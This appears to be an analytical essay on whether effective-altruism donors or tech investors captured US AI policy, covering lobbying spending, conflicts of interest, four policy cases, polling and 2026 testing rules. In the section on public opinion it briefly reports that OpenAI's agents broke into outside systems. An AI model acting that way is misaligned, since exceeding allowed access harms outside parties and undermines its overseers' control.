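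Either side can appear outspent, depending on which totals are compared. The half a billion dollars that went to AI safety in 2025 far exceeds the $71 million that Issue One counted in federal lobbying by eight large technology companies. But the $28–31 million that RAND and Horizon received over roughly two years is close to what Meta alone spent on lobbying in one year. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025. That is probably the fairest figure to compare with the policy grants, though it leaves out companies' advertising and gifts to think tanks.

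The money also pays for different things. A grant can support a researcher for years before any bill exists, whereas a lobbyist usually asks for particular wording. In the second quarter of 2026, six technology companies employed 324 lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress. Horizon's 15 fellows were far fewer, but they worked inside congressional offices.

### Investors in government

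After the 2024 election the investors could reach the White House without lobbyists. Marc Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, helping Trump with appointments and policy, according to a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. The profile also cites a Bloomberg report that his firm influenced the contents of Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Anyone who counts RAND's help with Biden's order as evidence of influence would have to count the involvement of Andreessen and his firm too.

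Andreessen gave $3 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in spring 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Trump's political committee $25 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Sriram Krishnan went from Andreessen Horowitz to the White House staff. By mid-2026 Andreessen was also on a White House advisory council with Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Oracle's Larry Ellison, all of whom had large financial interests in AI policy. Such advisers can make their case to the officials who issue rules, though they can't issue rules themselves.

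Sacks had much more power than an adviser on a council, and he kept many of his investments. Weiss (2025), citing a government ethics memo, reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had first sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. He also gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, according to Issue One. The advocacy group Public Citizen, citing a New York Times investigation, said he still had at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, and called on him to resign.

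Federal criminal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House gave Sacks waivers from this rule so he could work on AI and cryptocurrency policy. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025). She compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance and argued that they lacked the objective analysis that would protect the public. Senator Warren's office (2025) released a letter asking Sacks whether he had exceeded the time limit on his temporary post.

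In late 2025 the Times concluded that Sacks "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his role, which he denied (Fortune, 2025). Its examples included his push to loosen chip export controls and his part in the deal to sell chips to the United Arab Emirates. Sacks replied that the reporters had "strung together a bunch of anecdotes that don't support the headline" (The Block, *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict*). He also hired defamation lawyers, and dozens of friends in the technology industry defended him on X.

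He has a point about the number. By 2025 almost any software company had some tie to AI, so the 449 stakes could include many that his decisions barely touched. How much the stakes were worth and which of them his policies helped matter more. But he had a conflict of interest regardless of the count, because he was shaping federal AI policy while he had a financial interest in the industry. The White House needed to waive the rules only because they applied to him.

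Sacks's conflict was more serious than Matheny's, so anyone who thinks Matheny's position was disqualifying can't easily excuse Sacks's. Matheny advised the government from outside, and Anthropic set up its trust so that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company. Sacks held public office and owned investments that his own decisions could affect. Neither case proves that anyone changed a policy for money, and Sacks had believed in light regulation long before he joined the government.

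### Who disclosed what

Hiding who pays an aide does a different kind of harm from the size of the payment. A senator who doesn't know who the sponsor is can't allow for its influence, even if the sum is small.

Open Philanthropy and its successor, Coefficient Giving, were fairly open about their grants. They published most of them, though no law required it, and critics got much of their evidence from those records. But Coefficient Giving does not list all its grants. Horizon has received millions more through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy people in technology, so the public can't easily tell whose money it was. Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum, but the largest gifts the Examiner identified came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

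The law requires the companies to file regular, detailed lobbying reports. A published waiver also put Sacks's conflict of interest on the record without removing it, although the Times alleged that he had not fully disclosed the investments he kept.

Both sides were least transparent in election campaigns and online. Public First and Humans First did not disclose some of their funding, and Leading the Future moved money through new Delaware companies. The least transparent effort may have been the conservative influencers' posts attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026. Nobody has established who organised those posts or whether anyone paid for them, whereas the Examiner could look up who had paid for Horizon's fellows.

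## Was it capture? Policy outcomes and who gained

Money and access gave the donors a chance to influence policy. Proving capture under Carpenter and Moss's test also requires showing that policy moved away from the public interest, and that the donors or their allies intended this and caused an appreciable part of it. The policies critics cite most often are Biden's AI order, the AI Safety Institute, the AI diffusion rule and California's SB 1047.

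### Choosing a standard

People disagree about what AI rules are for. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, who named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and innovation in far fewer.

Daniel Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one possible standard is the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That standard gives little guidance here because Congress has passed almost nothing on frontier models. Polls are a rougher substitute. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards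 even if that slowed development.

By this standard, a safety rule does not depart from the public interest just because effective altruists wanted it. Critics can fairly object that poll respondents don't have to pay for the rule, so its costs have to count too.

### The four cases

| Policy | Did it move away from the public interest? | Whom did it favour? | Did people with EA funding cause it? |
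|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Hard to argue | People who wanted early warning of dangerous models | In part |
| AI Safety Institute | Only if voluntary tests displaced stricter rules | Possibly the companies it tested | They influenced its staffing and ideas |
| AI diffusion rule | Arguably, because of the costs to allies | American developers, over Chinese ones | In part, alongside China hawks |
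| SB 1047 | It never took effect | Its sponsors' cause | Yes, openly |

Biden's order is the federal case with the strongest evidence of influence, because RAND staff drafted text for it. It is much harder to show that the public lost anything. The order made a few rich companies describe their models and safety tests to the Commerce Department, so a critic would have to argue that the danger was too remote to justify even this reporting.

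The AI Safety Institute may have served the companies better than it served the donors. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Yew and Judge on how technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. The institute fits that description because it tested models only with their makers' permission, and OpenAI supported writing it into law while opposing SB 1047. If OpenAI was using a mild regulator to keep a stricter one away, that would be corrosive capture. But Congress was not close to creating a stricter regulator in 2024, so the institute probably didn't displace one.

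Of the three federal policies, the diffusion rule comes closest to capture. Its caps would have hurt friendly countries, and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, supported it. People from EA-funded institutions supplied much of the thinking behind it. However, officials who cared mainly about China had enough reason to write some rule of this kind anyway, and nobody has shown which provisions they would have left out without the researchers' advice. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, since the rule also addressed smuggling, which turned out to be a serious problem.

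EA-funded advocates had the clearest influence on California's SB 1047, but elected officials decided the outcome. The legislature passed the bill by large margins, and the governor vetoed it. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Wallach complained that one contributor's data could not separate capture from "business winning arguments legitimately". Dean Ball's account of SB 1047 has the same problem, because legislators who listened to the only groups that turned up may also have found them persuasive.

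Wallach pointed out that hardly any case meets Carpenter and Moss's definition without controversy. Even their best example, the airline regulator of the early 1970s, is open to doubt. A policy that fails the test may therefore still have served a special interest. But Wallach also thought that accusing an agency of capture lets the accuser avoid showing that its policy is bad, and this has happened in much of the argument about effective altruism.

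The accusers' own victories might also count as capture. Investors who wanted Biden's order repealed had excellent access to Trump, while the polls suggest that most people wanted more regulation. But Trump had promised the repeal before he was elected, and Carpenter and Moss are reluctant to call deregulation capture when it comes through elections. His December 2025 order against state AI laws is a better candidate, because Congress had just declined for the second time to override those laws. Andreessen's firm reportedly influenced the order's contents, though a single press report is weak evidence of cause.

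### Would the rules have protected large companies?

There are good general reasons to expect commercial capture in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers then turn to the dominant companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from industries that AI threatens, such as education, health care, law and the media. Those industries might want to hold AI companies back.

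A rule's burden on small firms depends mostly on its thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with SB 1047 had cost a developer $2 million a year for auditors, lawyers and safety staff. That would have been 2% of the $100 million computing cost of the cheapest model the bill covered, and 0.2% of the cost of a billion-dollar model. A start-up training a $5 million model would have paid nothing. The bill would thus have favoured the very largest developers over slightly smaller ones, as Peltzman's theory predicts, but even the smaller ones would have been able to spend $100 million on a single model.

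Because Biden's order had no minimum cost, it could have come to cover cheaper training runs over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million would cost $25 million four years later. SB 1047 would no longer have covered that run, but the order's threshold would still have applied to it unless the Commerce Department changed the threshold. California's SB 53 deals with this problem through a revenue threshold.

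SB 1047 could also have hurt start-ups indirectly, even those with no compliance costs, if a developer such as Meta had decided not to release an open model that they would have built on. This is probably the best remaining argument that the bill would have hurt "Little Tech", but nobody has measured how large the effect would have been.

The companies did not act as though they expected these policies to protect them. Most large developers fought SB 1047, and Nvidia and Oracle fought the diffusion rule. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues asked the experts they interviewed what industry capture of AI policy would look like, and most worried that it would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. An economist in one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered "when we're talking about billion-dollar training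 runs", because the cost of training already kept most competitors out.

Wei and colleagues also reported that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy by then, and the researchers doubted the sincerity of some of the accusations, including those by Andreessen and his firm. The study's limits include its small sample and Wei's fellowship at RAND. The researchers also asked only about industry, so the interviews can't show whether donors captured policy.

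In one of the interviews, a former congressional staffer said that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. The staffer was talking about industry-funded experts, but the same could be true of the donor-funded Horizon fellows.

Tran and colleagues later examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture policy through public comments alone. Their results also suggest that advocacy groups, including EA-funded ones, have an advantage in supplying evidence. But public comments are the most open channel of influence, and RAND's drafts for Biden's executive order reached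 the White House through a different channel.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, counted 249 instances of what they consider capture mechanisms. These were most often accompanied by arguments that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Accelerationists and Trump officials use those arguments much more than people who warn of catastrophe do. The count shows how companies try to influence policy, but showing that they changed any particular rule would take further evidence.

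### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic's accusers have produced no figures showing the effects one would expect if it had profited from safety rules, such as a rival delaying a model or paying far more to comply. Few of the rules lasted long enough for such figures to exist. Trump revoked Biden's AI order within 15 months, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and nobody enforced the diffusion rule.

The main exception is SB 53, which requires safety documents that Anthropic already published. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this sort of law because it turns their existing practices into a duty for their competitors. But Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Meta hardly objected to SB 53.

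Chip controls have probably helped Anthropic more, by holding back its Chinese competitors, though they also help other American developers. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put a large contract at risk, and the government made it temporarily withdraw its two newest models. These losses count against the claim that Anthropic had taken control of policy, but they do not disprove the accusation about its motives, because a company can try to capture its regulators and fail.

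### Was public opinion manufactured?

David Sacks blamed donors' money for Americans' distrust of AI. Polls can show whether opinion changed after the donors spent it, but not what Americans would have thought otherwise.

Between 2023 and 2026, concern that AI might end humanity rose only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that it rose from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it was 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026. Donors spent far more on AI safety over those years, but to have caused this change they would have had to persuade liberals but not conservatives. That is possible if their message travels mainly through media that liberals trust. It seems more likely that liberals grew warier of AI partly because Trump and the technology industry had embraced each other.

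Fear was also widespread before the alleged campaign of summer 2026. An NBC News poll that ended on March 3 found that 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026). Quinnipiac found in late September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Between March and September, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems and the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown.

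Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 adults, which ran from September 13 to 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity: 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Public First, the London company that ran the poll, is not Brad Carson's political network of the same name.

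Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown the day before the poll began, and the news probably pushed the numbers up. If so, company chiefs influenced the respondents, although 74% of people in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Still, about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, and only 26% thought they were marketing their products.

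The gap between the parties depends on the question asked. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether AI was at least somewhat risky for society, while YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports how many people called AI's risks "very serious".

| Poll and question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
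| University of Wisconsin–Madison: AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| YouGov: AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| Politico: at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | – | 60% of Trump voters |
| Politico: pause development | 58% of Harris voters | – | 44% of Trump voters |

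Republicans are about as likely as Democrats to see some danger in AI, but they worry less and are less willing to stop its development. Landymore notes that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call human extinction almost certain. A campaign run by left-wing donors would not obviously produce that result.

Poll wording also affects how radical people sound. When Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing AI development, 48% chose a pause. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, 47% chose that, and 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate their systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped. A group could choose questions that make the public look more frightened, but news organisations and universities ran these polls.

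Fear of extinction from AI had not yet become a political priority by early summer. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. If donors had set out to create a mass movement, they had reached many voters but persuaded few to make AI a priority. This supports Matthew Adelstein's reply to Sacks that extinction was not most people's main concern about AI.

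### Why a hostile administration adopted testing and audits

In 2026, Trump's officials kept federal testing of AI models, then added a review of new models before release and agreed with the companies on outside audits. If the testing had depended on effective altruists in the government, it should have faded once their opponents took over.

The experiment was not clean, because Paul Christiano still worked at the renamed safety institute and Anthropic supplied the warning about Mythos that alarmed the Treasury. Ideas can also outlast the people who brought them into government, as James Kwak's theory of cultural capture would predict.

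New capabilities explain the timing best. Officials who had delayed for months moved quickly after Mythos showed that a model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The influence of the security agencies explains why the June order included a classified test and gave the director of the NSA a deciding role. The order covered hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control, which effective altruists would have wanted to include.

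Company pressure better explains the September accord, which was voluntary and followed the companies' own request for a slower pace. But it can't explain why the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. The accord's promise of outside auditors is also the measure that AI safety advocates influenced most, since they had been asking for audits since at least SB 1047.

*Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), in Truthdig, argues that the administration treats American technological primacy as a matter of national security, and so can oppose a slowdown as strategically dangerous. The same priority would explain why officials mocked fears of an AI takeover while testing models for hacking, since testing protects American networks and a slowdown might help China.

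These events weaken the claim that only a captured government would want to test AI models. They are less informative about 2023, because Biden's officials acted before any model could do what Mythos did. Those officials relied on forecasts, many of which came from people with EA funding. The forecasts about hacking have since proved fairly accurate, which makes it harder to call them a pretext.

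### Too close to the companies?

Other critics think effective altruism has served the AI industry rather than restrained it. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues from the left that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have become entangled with AI companies and are too willing to let machines inherit the future. Williams wants "humanists" to lead instead.

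Williams and Sacks can point to the same ties, including the donors' early investments in Anthropic. If Sacks is right, those ties should lead to strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, whereas Williams's argument implies rules too mild to stop any company, because the donors get richer as Anthropic does. California's law on publishing safety plans and the federal system of voluntary testing look more like the mild rules Williams's argument implies.

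The movement's record is mixed, though. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, which Anthropic then got weakened, and the center later criticised Anthropic for dropping a safety promise. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote an essay for AI Frontiers, the site that published Williams, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Critics on the right usually treat Hendrycks and Anthropic as parts of one network.

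The rules could also be mild because companies with no ties to the movement out-lobbied it. Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 for their own reasons, and a donor with no shares in Anthropic would have faced the same opposition.
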